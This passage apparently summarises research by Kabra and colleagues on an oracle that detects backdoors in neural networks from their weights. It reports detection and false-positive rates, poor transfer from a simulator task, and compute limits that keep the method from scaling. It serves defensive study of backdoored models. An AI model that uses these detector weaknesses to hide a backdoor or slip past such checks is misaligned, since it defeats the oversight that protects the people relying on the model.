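The statistic was better on the backdoor it suited best, but the oracle was much better on the last two types. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

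Training on the first task did not help with the second overall. An oracle that started with the simulator's learned way of reading weights scored 0.73 on the mixture, compared with 0.81 for one trained from scratch. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism itself. Their method of feeding in every weight takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters, so it would not work even on the 190-million-parameter models that Goworek and colleagues gave to Astra.
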